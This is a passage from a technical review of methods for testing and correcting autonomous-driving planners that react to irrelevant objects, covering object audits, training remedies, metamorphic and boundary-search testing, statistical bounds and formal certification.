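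Testing a planner by editing scenes requires someone to guess which objects to move. Guo and colleagues instead use CADET, mentioned earlier, to check every object automatically. CADET compares each object's influence on the plan with its physical relevance, and it works on a trained planner without retraining it.

The influence $r_i$ is the change in the plan when CADET removes object $i$ from the planner's internal object list. The physical relevance is

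$$\rho_i = c_i\,\omega_i\,\max(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ measures how far the object, or its predicted movement over a short time, overlaps the ego vehicle's path. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer, and is zero for objects that stand still off the path or are moving away. The detector's confidence is $c_i$, and $\omega_i$ is a weight that is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The final score combines influence and physics:

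$$\mathrm{PCR}_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}\,(1-\rho_i)$$

If $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6, CADET sets the score to zero, which protects objects that are clearly relevant. It flags an object as spurious if the score exceeds 0.5. (A further factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies with the weather or location, but the audit of single frames could not use it.)

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner with two deliberate faults. It braked for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunny weather. Mailboxes in these scenes had an average influence of 0.84 and an average $\rho$ of 0.06. A mailbox with those values scores 0.79, so the method flags it as spurious. A vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, with an average influence of 0.76 and a $\rho$ of 0.78, is not flagged.

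| What the method uses | Flagged objects that are spurious | Spurious objects that it flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 34% | 92% | 0.50 |
| Physics only | 19% | 91% | 0.31 |
| Both | 95% | 89% | 0.92 |

F1 combines the two percentages and is 1 for a perfect method. Influence alone also flags relevant vehicles, and physics alone also flags trees that the planner already ignores. Combining influence and physics gives a clearly better score, but the test is biased towards this method because objects in the artificial scenes are irrelevant mainly because they stand still away from the path, and $\rho$ measures almost the same thing. When the planner relied only weakly on the mailboxes and billboards, F1 fell to 0.61.

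### What the audit found in a real planner

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected objects. Removing an object rated as relevant on physical grounds changed the plan by 4.6% on average, 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one (0.5%). But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant object.

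That last comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame has about 50 objects, around 40 of them irrelevant according to the physics-based ratings. The highest of 40 varying values is well above their average, so part of the 4.8% may come from small, unsystematic reactions. CADET has no noise floor like the one in the deletion tests, so we can't tell how large that part is.

The ratio of 9.5 applies to single objects, however, so it can understate the combined effect of irrelevant ones. Removing all the irrelevant objects in a frame changed the plan by about 11% on the study's scale, more than twice the effect of removing one relevant object. As in the tests on prediction models, many small effects add up, although removing so many objects also produces an unusual scene.

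The formula divides by the largest $r_j$, so the most influential object in every frame gets an influence of 1, however small its actual effect. On an almost empty road, CADET could therefore flag a tree that shifts the plan by a millimetre.

Low detector confidence causes a more dangerous error. Suppose a car is directly in the ego vehicle's path, so $\pi_i = 1$, with a class weight of 1. If the detector is 90% confident, $\rho_i$ is 0.9 and CADET protects the car. If something partly hides the car and the confidence drops to 45%, $\rho_i$ drops to 0.45. If the car is also the most influential object in the scene, it scores 0.55 and CADET flags it as spurious, even though it is still directly in the vehicle's path.

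### An object that matters only through another

CADET compares each object only with the ego vehicle, so a natural test for it is an object that affects the ego vehicle through another road user. Suppose the ego vehicle and a second car are both driving at 15 m/s, with the second car slightly ahead in the next lane. A broken-down lorry blocks that lane 50 m in front of the second car. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s², the second car needs 43 m to stop. Its driver has only about half a second to spare and may well move into the ego vehicle's lane instead of braking, so a careful planner would slow down now to leave room.

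The lorry is stationary and outside the ego vehicle's path, so its $\pi$, $\tau$ and $\rho$ are all zero. If it is the planner's main reason for slowing down, it scores the maximum of 1 and CADET flags it as spurious. The second car's physical relevance is also close to zero, because its current velocity keeps it in its own lane. CADET detects the danger only once the car starts to move sideways.

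A parked van that hides a pedestrian fails the test for the same reason. It is sensible for a planner to slow down for the van, but CADET would count this as a fault. The problem does not arise for the first car in a queue. That car may affect the ego vehicle only through the cars behind it, but it is in the ego vehicle's path, so $\rho$ is high. The formula does better here than the human labels, because the annotators deliberately left such cars out.

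One repair would be to calculate $\rho$ between every pair of objects and protect those that could affect a road user near the ego vehicle. For 50 objects, that is only 2,450 ordered pairs. In dense traffic, however, almost every road user could affect another, so the method would also protect most of the spurious objects. Guo and colleagues plan to add a criterion for groups, but it is meant to find shortcuts that a planner spreads over many objects. They report a related error, in which CADET occasionally flags a slow, distant car that is about to cut in.

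### Masking the flagged objects

CADET can also mask the flagged objects while the planner is running and let it plan again. In the most extreme artificial scene, the planner braked for three objects beside a clear road and covered 23.0 m, compared with 35.9 m when the objects were masked.

The effect on SparseDrive was less convincing. Masking raised the stability score only from 0.887 to 0.896, and Guo and colleagues note that this score overstates the benefit because they selected its test objects with the same $\rho$ they used for masking. The average distance from the recorded path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 m, and the collision rate in this open-loop test rose from 0 to 0.08%. They take the small size of these changes as proof that the distance measure cannot detect spurious reliance. The changes could equally mean that the masked objects carried useful information, such as where the road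 runs. Only a closed-loop test could show which explanation is right, and they did not run one.

Masking also lets errors in the audit affect how the vehicle drives. In the example above, masking would hide the lorry from the planner, which would then speed up. Because masking can only remove reactions, it cannot help a planner that ignores a warning sign in its lane.

### Deleting irrelevant objects during training

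Training can address the problem. Roelofs and colleagues retrained a version of MultiPath++ on scenes from which they had deleted road users at random, each with a probability of 10%, while keeping the recorded path as the right answer. They then repeated the test in which all non-causal agents are removed.

| Deleted during training | minADE in original scenes | Change after the test deletion | Relative change |
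|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| Any road user except those whose path the model must predict | 0.948 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
| Only stationary ones among these | 0.819 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |

Deleting stationary road users improved both accuracy and stability. In a separate experiment, deleting only those that people had labelled as non-causal lowered the change from 0.150 to 0.138 m, but the relative change only from 38% to 37%. Adding ordinary data helped more. Increasing the training set from 10% of the recordings to all of them reduced the change from 0.448 to 0.226 m and the relative change from 37% to 25%. Using 80% of the recordings was enough for most of that gain, so collecting more of the same may not help much further.

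Deleting an object from training scenes trains the network to ignore it, which is harmful if the object matters. For example, a network trained on scenes with a parked van removed but the recorded path unchanged may learn to drive less cautiously near parked vans in general. The handwritten-digit experiments showed the same risk, as training the network to be insensitive suppressed correct reactions.

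*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* therefore trains the network to react in proportion. A simulator supplies the true effect of removing each road user. If removing $i$ has less effect than removing $j$, the network's internal description of the scene should also change less, and training penalises it by

$$\max(0,\; d_i - d_j + m)$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the changes in that description and $m$ is a small safety margin. Both overreaction and indifference raise the penalty. On recorded movements of basketball players, this lowered the average prediction error from 0.562 to 0.544 m, while deleting irrelevant players during training raised it to 0.569 m. The gain is small, and the method has yet to show that it works for cars. It does have the advantage of training for both demands of stability.

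### Subtracting the context

Another approach leaves the scenes unchanged and alters the network. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, start from the idea that the surroundings $Z$ influence both what the planner sees, $S$, and what the driver does, $Y$. If cars in the recordings mostly brake at junctions, a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one. Causal theory offers a correction known as backdoor adjustment, which averages over all kinds of surroundings:

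$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S, z)\,P(z)$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means setting the scene deliberately instead of taking it as it occurs in the recordings. Since nobody can list every kind of scene, CausalVAD sorts the internal descriptions produced by an already trained planner into 19 typical patterns. A new planner then estimates how much of each object's description these patterns can predict and subtracts some of that predictable part.

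On nuScenes, the modified planner reduced the average distance from the recorded path from 0.74 to 0.54 m and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. Under heavy artificial noise in the descriptions of other road users, its collision rate rose to 0.38%, compared with 1.87% for the original planner. The modification adds 6 ms of computing time per plan.

It is less clear that the planner has learned causes. Tang and colleagues describe their method as an approximation and say they have not proved that it identifies causal effects. The 19 patterns come from the same recordings as the original planner, so they contain no information about which correlations are spurious. When the researchers set the vehicle's measured speed to zero, the error rose about ninefold in both planners, from 0.54 to 4.80 m with the new method and from 0.74 to 6.94 m without it. A sound planner should also react to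 its own speed, so this test doesn't isolate reliance on spurious correlations. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the planner completed 19% of the routes successfully with the new method, compared with 14% without it and 49% for the best planner in the comparison. Deleting or moving irrelevant objects would have tested the study's claim most directly, but the study did not do this.

### Adding the scenes that are missing

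Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend, but did not test, more varied training data, with new kinds of obstacles and a less predictable driver to imitate. This adds scenes where $x \neq z$, and it is the only remedy here that removes the ambiguity. From scenes where the driver goes straight past cones beside a clear road, the planner could learn that cones alone are no reason to swerve. Scenes where a sign blocks the lane without cones would correct the opposite fault, failing to swerve around an obstacle that has no cones, which masking and deletion cannot do.

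It is hard to know which scenes to add, so De Haan and colleagues propose using the network's own uncertainty to choose them. They train one network that can work with any of its inputs switched off, so each set of inputs left on is a guess about the true causes. They then find the situations where these sets lead to the most different actions and ask an expert what to do there. In their tests on computer games and simple control tasks, this took far fewer questions than a standard method that also consults an expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid the questions by choosing the state from which each demonstration starts. They prove that under certain assumptions their method never hides a true cause from the network, but they applied it only to two simple control problems.

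Both ideas suit a simulator better than a road, since asking a human driver to demonstrate a late reaction to an oncoming car would be dangerous. In CARLA the expert is a program, so it can drive through a scene with the roadworks moved to the opposite lane, or start with the vehicle turned 15 degrees into traffic, and its actions can be used directly in the next round of training.

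## Testing whether a judgement survives small changes

After a planner has been corrected with extra training scenes, it still needs to be tested on arrangements those scenes didn't include. The test has five steps. A tester chooses the physical changes and their ranges, states how the output should respond, measures how much the output varies when nothing has changed, searches for flips in the judgement, and confirms them with the software driving the vehicle.

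### Choosing the changes and their ranges

For a parked car, a tester might try sideways shifts of up to 50 cm and turns of up to 5 degrees. The range should cover the variation found on ordinary streets and extend past the point where the correct decision changes. If every shift leaves plenty of clearance, a planner that never reacts to parked cars will pass the test.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) describes series of simulated scenes in which one measured quantity changes at a time. In one series, the gap between two parked cars narrows from 3.64 m to zero in 12 steps. The ego vehicle is 1.84 m wide, and a gap counts as blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 m, which allows for mirrors and some clearance. The correct answer for every scene is therefore fixed before any driving software is run on it.

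The answer comes from measured geometry rather than from whether a reference driver gets through, because reference drivers make mistakes. In another series, a vending machine stuck out into the lane, and the rule-based reference driver hit it in all 36 runs even though the machine always left at least 2.32 m clear.

Simulated objects also have to stay where the tester puts them. Bulat and colleagues considered 23 roadside objects. Two failed the layout checks, and seven more tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulated physics started. Even after this screening, a vending machine toppled in one later scene, so they excluded that scene. Without such checks, a tester could think the planner was reacting to a 20 cm shift when the object had actually fallen into the lane.

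Ranges are harder to justify for changes to images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, strengthened each distortion until they could no longer understand the scene, then used the level just before that as the maximum. But a person who can barely make out the road would probably slow down, so the correct decision may change well before that maximum.

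### Rules for what should change and what should not

Testers seldom know the ideal speed for a scene, but they can often say how it should compare with the speed in a slightly different scene. A rule for how outputs should compare when the input changes is called a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates the idea with the sine function. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program's answers for 0.7 and −0.7 differ only in sign.

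*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses relations in which the output must stay the same, increase or decrease. These relations might also apply to small physical changes in a scene.

| Change to the scene | What must follow | When the rule does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| List the same objects in a different order | Same plan | Never |
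| Place a box on the far pavement | Same speed and path | The box hides a place where someone could step out |
| Move a parked car 20 cm away from the lane | Speed does not fall | The car now hides a driveway |
| Move a parked car until too little clearance remains | Vehicle slows, stops or moves over | Never |
| Put a stopped car in the lane ahead | Speed falls | A free lane lets the vehicle pass at the same speed |
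| Remove the only obstacle from a blocked lane | Vehicle drives on | There is another reason to wait |

The test on Apollo's lidar software and the planning invariants in PlanFuzz used only relations in which something must stay the same. To check both demands of stability, a test also needs relations in which something must change. *MarMot* (2023) points out that a system can satisfy both kinds and still be wrong. For example, a vehicle that must slow down between two scenes can meet that requirement while driving too fast in both, as long as it is slightly slower in the second.

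The last column of the table is often the difficult part. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires the speed to fall when a vehicle or pedestrian appears ahead. It also requires the steering to stay unchanged when more road users are added to a scene where the ego vehicle is avoiding an obstacle. The second rule is too strict, because a new car may be standing where the ego vehicle was about to steer. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules and asks three experts whether each relation matches its rule. This saves work, but a relation that matches its rule can still have exceptions on a particular street.

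Testing whether a judgement stays the same also requires a tolerance. *DeepTest* (2017) notes that a tight tolerance produces false alarms and a loose one misses faults, so it allows the steering angle to deviate by about as much as the network's usual error on unaltered images. A network with twice the error may then deviate twice as far, which makes the test easier for the worse network. A tolerance based on consequences, such as how much clearance the deviation uses up, avoids this problem.

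### How much repeated runs differ

A flip means little if the output also changes when the tester repeats the same scene. In closed-loop tests, this variation can come from the driving software, the simulator or both. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found large differences between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues later found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA could give varying results.

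Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scene five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 out of 100. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged, so the decisions that led to the collision were the same. A tester who records the decisions as well as the final score can tell whether a different score came from a different decision.

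Variation can also begin before any contact. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that small differences in graphics processors' calculations shift the first planned path by a few centimetres, which the closed loop then amplifies. On the same processor model, a single episode's score had a standard deviation of 12 points, but the average over all the repeated scenarios moved by only 0.4 points.

The noise floor also depends on which system is driving, so a floor measured with one system can't be reused for another. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a rule-based driver produced exactly the same speeds in three runs of an emergency-braking scenario, while the speeds of a driver trained by trial and error varied considerably between runs.

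Some researchers remove unreliable tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests with varying outcomes, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritises tests on which two simulators agree. Both methods reduce false alarms but can remove the scenes that matter most here. Near a decision boundary, a few centimetres of noise are enough to change the outcome, so mixed results may indicate a small margin.

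A better test compares rates across repeated runs. Suppose the vehicle stops in 2 of 20 runs of the original scene and in 9 of 20 runs after a parked car has moved 20 cm. If the move had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, according to an exact test. Three runs of each arrangement are too few, because even if the vehicle stopped in all three runs of one and none of the other, the same test would give a 10% probability of a difference that large arising by chance.

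Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects so that each stuck out 0.5 m into an otherwise wide road. TFv6, a learned driving system, passed 12 of them in every run but did not pass the vending machine or the plastic chair in two of three runs each. The type of object may have changed the decision even though the free space was the same, but more runs are needed to confirm this.

### Finding the boundary by halving

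Suppose a planner drives past a parked car in its original position and stops if the car is 1 m closer to the lane. The tester tries 50 cm. If the planner still drives on, the boundary lies between 50 cm and 1 m, and the next test is at 75 cm. Each test halves the remaining interval, so after $k$ tests its width is

$$\frac{1\ \text{m}}{2^k}$$

Seven tests narrow it to 0.78 cm. Testing at equal steps of that size would take 127 tests.

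The result is the distance to the boundary in one direction. The margin may be smaller because it covers changes of any kind. For example, a shift of 40 cm alone might not change the planner's decision, while a shift of 15 cm combined with a turn of 3 degrees might make it stop.

Halving is also sensitive to noise, because a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the boundary. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all seven are right in only 48% of searches. Running each position five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 94%, but takes 35 runs. Answers become less reliable close to the boundary, so both percentages would be lower in practice.

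The method assumes that there is only one boundary. A table in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), for lane changes by CARLA's own autopilot, shows that this assumption can fail. In one row, which covers parameter values from 25 to 320, the verdict changes between 30 and 35 and changes back between 45 and 50. A tester who checked only the two ends would see the same verdict at both and would not search for a boundary between them.

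TFv6 produced a similar pattern in a scene with a vending machine and two bins at the roadside. It did not pass the objects in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into the lane. It passed in every run only when the objects stuck out furthest. Bulat and colleagues suspect that it reacted to the clutter itself.

A coarse sweep reduces the risk of missing a region of wrong answers. The tester checks positions at regular steps, then halves every interval in which the answer changes. With 10 cm steps, the sweep finds every region of wrong answers wider than 10 cm but can miss narrower ones. Because of noise, the tester needs several runs at each position.

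Bulat and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the results of a sweep instead of halving:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-x^*)}}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of a decision at gap width $x$, $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is, and $x^*$ is the width at which the probability is one half. They fit one curve for attempting to drive through and another for getting through without contact. The table gives the results for the gap between the two parked cars, with three runs at each of 12 widths.

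| Driving system | Attempts half the time at | Passes without contact half the time at | Stops at blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reference | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | attempts every width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 |
| SimLingo | attempts every width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 |

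The dangerous widths lie between the two boundaries, where the system still tries to pass but no longer fits through cleanly. For TFv6 this region is 2 cm wide. BridgeDrive attempted even the completely closed gap, and in one run it pushed a parked car 55 m. The boundaries are uncertain because there were so few runs (TFv6's attempt boundary has a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.06 m), so small differences between systems mean little.

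### Searching for pairs with opposite outcomes

Halving searches along one line, but a street with five parked cars has at least 15 quantities to vary, counting two coordinates and an angle for each car. Evolutionary search can vary many of them at once. It starts with a set of scenes, changes them at random, keeps the ones that score best and repeats.

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, used this method to look for pairs of nearly identical inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. Their tool, DeepJanus, gives each pair one score for closeness to the boundary and another for having members that are similar to each other but different from the pairs already found. The second score stops the search from returning the same weakness repeatedly.

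They tested a lane-keeping network by varying the shape of the road, with no other objects in the scene. The well-trained network failed almost only on roads that broke American highway design guidelines, while a poorly trained one also failed on many realistic roads. For parked cars, the tester would similarly check whether the failing arrangement could occur on a real street, and would also have to make sure that the correct decision was the same for both scenes in the pair.

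A search that, unlike PlanFuzz, has no access to the values inside the planner has to rely on observable measurements, such as the smallest clearance during a run.

A search often returns a crowded scene where most objects are unrelated to the failure. Delta debugging removes groups of elements and reruns the test, keeping each smaller version that still fails. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear. The result need not be the smallest possible scene, and it can depend on the order of removal. If either of two parked vans is enough to make a vehicle fail, the method keeps whichever van it didn't remove first.

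Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the method to tests whose outcomes vary between runs by repeating the runs and comparing the failures statistically. They tested it on a lift-control system and a small mobile robot, but not on cars. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, and shortening them also removed irrelevant events that had added randomness.

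### What a run of successes proves

Searches look for failures, so the share of failures they find says nothing about how often failures occur in traffic. Estimating that requires random samples. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

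$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. A fleet that met a million such scenes could still have up to 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to 0.001% would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 streets with 100 small variations each, and the variations of a street all tend to succeed or fail together, they may provide little more information than 30 trials, for which the bound is 9.5%.

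The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Apollo's lane-width fault shows how random testing can miss a rare failure. If a box stands on each side of a 2.7 m lane, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 m from the edge, the two distances add up to less than the critical 21 cm in 0.55% of scenes. If only 2% of the sampled scenes have boxes on both sides, the fault affects about one sampled scene in 9,000, and 3,000 random trials have a 72% chance of missing it. The failure rate would be below 0.1%, as the tester reported, but the fault could still occur in any narrow lane with a box on each side.

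### Features that matter only together

Random samples can also show which features of a scene influence the outcome. Unlike the local derivatives of the safe-distance formula, global sensitivity analysis covers the whole range of every feature, and it divides the variation in the output among the features. Its usual measures are the Sobol indices. For an output $Y$ and a feature $X_i$, the first-order index is

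$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

This is the share of the variation that $X_i$ explains alone, after averaging over everything else. The total index also includes every effect that $X_i$ has in combination with other features:

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the features except $X_i$. The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when all the other features are fixed.

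Suppose a van and a stack of cones each stand on the left or right side of a lane, independently and with equal probability. An approaching vehicle can drive round them if they are on the same side, but they block the lane if they are on opposite sides. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the positions of the van and the cones, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and let $Y = X_1X_2$, so that +1 means "go" and −1 means "stop".

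The average of $Y$ is 0 and its variance is 1. Knowing which side the van is on doesn't help to predict the decision, because the cones are equally likely to be on either side. Therefore $E[Y\mid X_1] = X_1E[X_2] = 0$, and the van's first-order index is 0. But once the cones are fixed, moving the van to the other side always flips the decision. The remaining variance is 1, so the van's total index is also 1. The cones have the same two indices.

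A tester who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither object matters, although the two together completely determine the outcome. A feature with a low first-order index and a high total index therefore needs to be tested together with others.

Estimating both indices takes a lot of computing time. A standard method needs $N(k+2)$ runs for $k$ features, where $N$ is the number of random base scenes, so ten features and 1,000 base scenes require 12,000 runs. Noise also distorts the total index. The method compares pairs of runs that differ only in one feature, and if noise accounts for 20% of the variation, a feature with no effect will appear to have a total index of about 0.2. Analysts can measure this noise floor by including a dummy feature known to have no effect.

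The indices depend on the chosen ranges, as does the bound for random trials. If the van moves by only 10 cm in the sampled scenes, its index may be close to zero because it never reaches the position where it would affect the judgement.

### From recordings to a real car

Testing on recordings is much cheaper than testing on vehicles, so it would help if recordings showed which changes are most harmful on the road. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this with 72 kinds of disturbance to camera images and lidar points. They first applied all of them to recorded data, then applied those that were fast enough to compute to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h along a 450 m street with parked cars. One of the two driving systems was a neural network that steered directly from camera images,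 and the other detected objects with lidar and then planned a path.

For the camera system, the steering error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But none of the five most harmful settings on the recordings were among the five most harmful on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, and two of the five most harmful settings matched.

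| Disturbance | Average effect on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | Mean squared steering error of 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Camera: raindrops | Mean squared steering error of 0.80 | Route completed at the highest strength |
| Lidar: uniform noise | 94% of detections kept | Collision after 10% of the route |
| Lidar: random thinning of points | 74% of detections kept | Route completed at the highest strength |

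An average over a recording does not show when the errors occur. During the lidar runs, parked cars briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. The average counts every missed detection equally, even though a miss as the vehicle passes a parked car can cause a collision.

The top-five comparison is weaker evidence than the individual cases. The study made only 119 runs on the road for more than 50 disturbances, many at several strengths, so it can have included few repeats. As a result, many settings have the same failure rate, and the choice of a top five is partly arbitrary. The study also altered sensor data, not the positions of objects, and used one street and one car. Still, a disturbance that looks harmless on recordings can clearly cause a collision. A tester who moves real parked cars should therefore reserve some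 road tests for changes that had little effect offline, instead of trying only the worst ones.

Retraining the camera network on disturbed images helped in the same street. With wet ground, mud on the windscreen, low sun or raindrops, the retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one.

Closed-loop results also depend on how success is measured. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. On the blocked gaps between two parked cars, SimLingo always drove into the obstruction and scored 52.2 on average, while the three systems that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6. Bulat and colleagues instead average how often a system passes a free gap without contact and how often it stops at a blocked one. A system that always stops then scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores no higher.

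### One limit for all scenes

A test usually ends with a limit, such as "safe up to this much noise". In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) asked whether one limit can cover every kind of scene. They used the Alpamayo R1 data from "Lost in Fog" and sorted most of the clips by driving situation. For each situation, they looked for the highest of four image noise levels (10, 30, 50 and 70) at which the planned path's average error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. For all clips together, the limit was 50.

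| Situation | Highest noise tolerated | 95% interval | The 15% allowance in metres | Severe deviations, when the stated reason changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | 50 | 10–70 | 0.20 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 30–70 | 0.26 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 70 | 30–70 | 0.23 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 70 | 50–70 | 0.47 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 70 | 50–70 | 0.32 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 70 | 50–70 | 0.37 | 11.8% |

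Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit is too strict for four of the six situations. The evidence for this is weak, because all the intervals overlap and the overall limit was nearly higher. On the clips with a known situation, the average error at noise level 70 was 2.214 m and the allowed maximum was 2.209 m, so the limit was 50 instead of 70 because of half a centimetre. The allowance is also a percentage, so it lets the error grow more in situations where the model was already inaccurate, by 37 cm at stop signals but only 20 cm in lane keeping.

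The last column is more convincing. A statistical model sorted the path changes into six bands, and a deviation counts as severe here if it falls in the highest two. Severe deviations were about four times as common at stop signals as in lane keeping (about 2.9% of all disturbed samples against 0.8%), although stop signals had the looser noise limit. Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain this by saying that failures at stop signals are rare but large. Their counts don't support the claim that they are rare, because the driving model's stated reason changed in 25% of the disturbed stop-signal samples and 26% of the lane-keeping ones. The bands measure only how far the path moved, so they don't show whether the vehicle would have hit anything.

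Steering around a parked vehicle, the case closest to the ones in this report, had the lowest limit, at 30. That limit is based on seven clips, so it only shows where more data would be useful. The same approach could give a separate limit in centimetres for moved objects in each type of scene.

### What the standards require

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component breaking. A planner that stops for two boxes beside an empty lane is one example, because it is working as its engineers built it. Riccio and Tonella summarise the standard's 2019 predecessor as requiring developers to identify unsafe situations and either show that they are sufficiently implausible or take countermeasures. Boundary search fits this requirement well because it finds the nearest failing scene, and the engineer then judges whether that scene could occur.

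Priyadershi and Frtunikj relate their limits to the 2022 edition. In their reading, a noise limit for each situation helps define the conditions under which the developer has shown the system to be safe, and identifies what can trigger a failure. The share of severe deviations would then help determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They call this exploratory, because automotive safety standards don't yet cover planners of this kind. The standard leaves the developer to set and justify the acceptance limits, and does not prescribe a number of trials or a shift in centimetres.

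UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't set a pass mark for road tests. A developer who claims that a planner is insensitive to the exact position of parked cars would need evidence, and 3,000 trials without a failure would support the claim only for the streets and positions in the sample.

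UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if the time left before impact exceeds a limit that depends on the difference in speed. A slightly earlier or later cut-in can therefore change whether this requirement applies. Tests with times just above the limit would show whether the system meets the requirement where it is hardest to meet.

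## Proving that no small change can flip a judgement

A tester can't try every position of a parked car, and random trials can only put an upper limit on how often the planner fails in the untested ones. A proof covers every position in a stated range, but it requires a mathematical description of the range and the software, so researchers have mostly applied proofs to single neural networks. They call an input certified if they can prove that no change within the range alters the network's answer.

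### Following a whole range through a network

The simplest method replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range and works out the range of the result. This loses information about how the numbers are related. Suppose a sign moves across two neighbouring pixels, so that one brightens from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other darkens from 0.8 to 0.2, and their sum is always 1. If the network changes its answer only when the sum falls below 0.5, this movement can never flip the answer. But the method gives each pixel a separate range of 0.2 to 0.8, which puts the sum anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, so the proof fails.

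Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, keep the connection by bounding each pixel with straight lines that depend on the size of the change. In their example, someone rotates a handwritten digit by an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and 45 degrees. The method samples a few angles and fits a line just below one pixel's values there, $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$, with $\varphi$ in radians. The pixel may still dip below this line between the samples. From a limit on how fast its value can change, the method calculates that the dip is at most 0.10, and lowers the line to

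$$0.97 - 0.90\varphi$$

The pixel's value cannot fall below this line at any angle in the range, and an upper line limits it from above. A verifier then propagates both lines through the network to bound the score for each label. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, this method certified 88% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 7% for separate ranges. On the largest network, which had 558,000 neurons, the method certified 82% of correct answers for rotations of up to 2 degrees, but took 1,652 seconds per image. That network classified only 40% of unaltered images correctly, so about a third of all images had both a correct answer and a certificate.

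A network may be robust even when the proof fails. When Balunović and colleagues shifted digits by up to two pixels in each direction, random trials found errors in 1% of the images and the proof succeeded for 77%, leaving 22% undecided. The result depends heavily on training. The 77% came from a network trained on shifted and deliberately disturbed images, and the method certified only 12% for a network with ordinary training. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier fast enough to use during training and was the first to verify a driving network against such changes.

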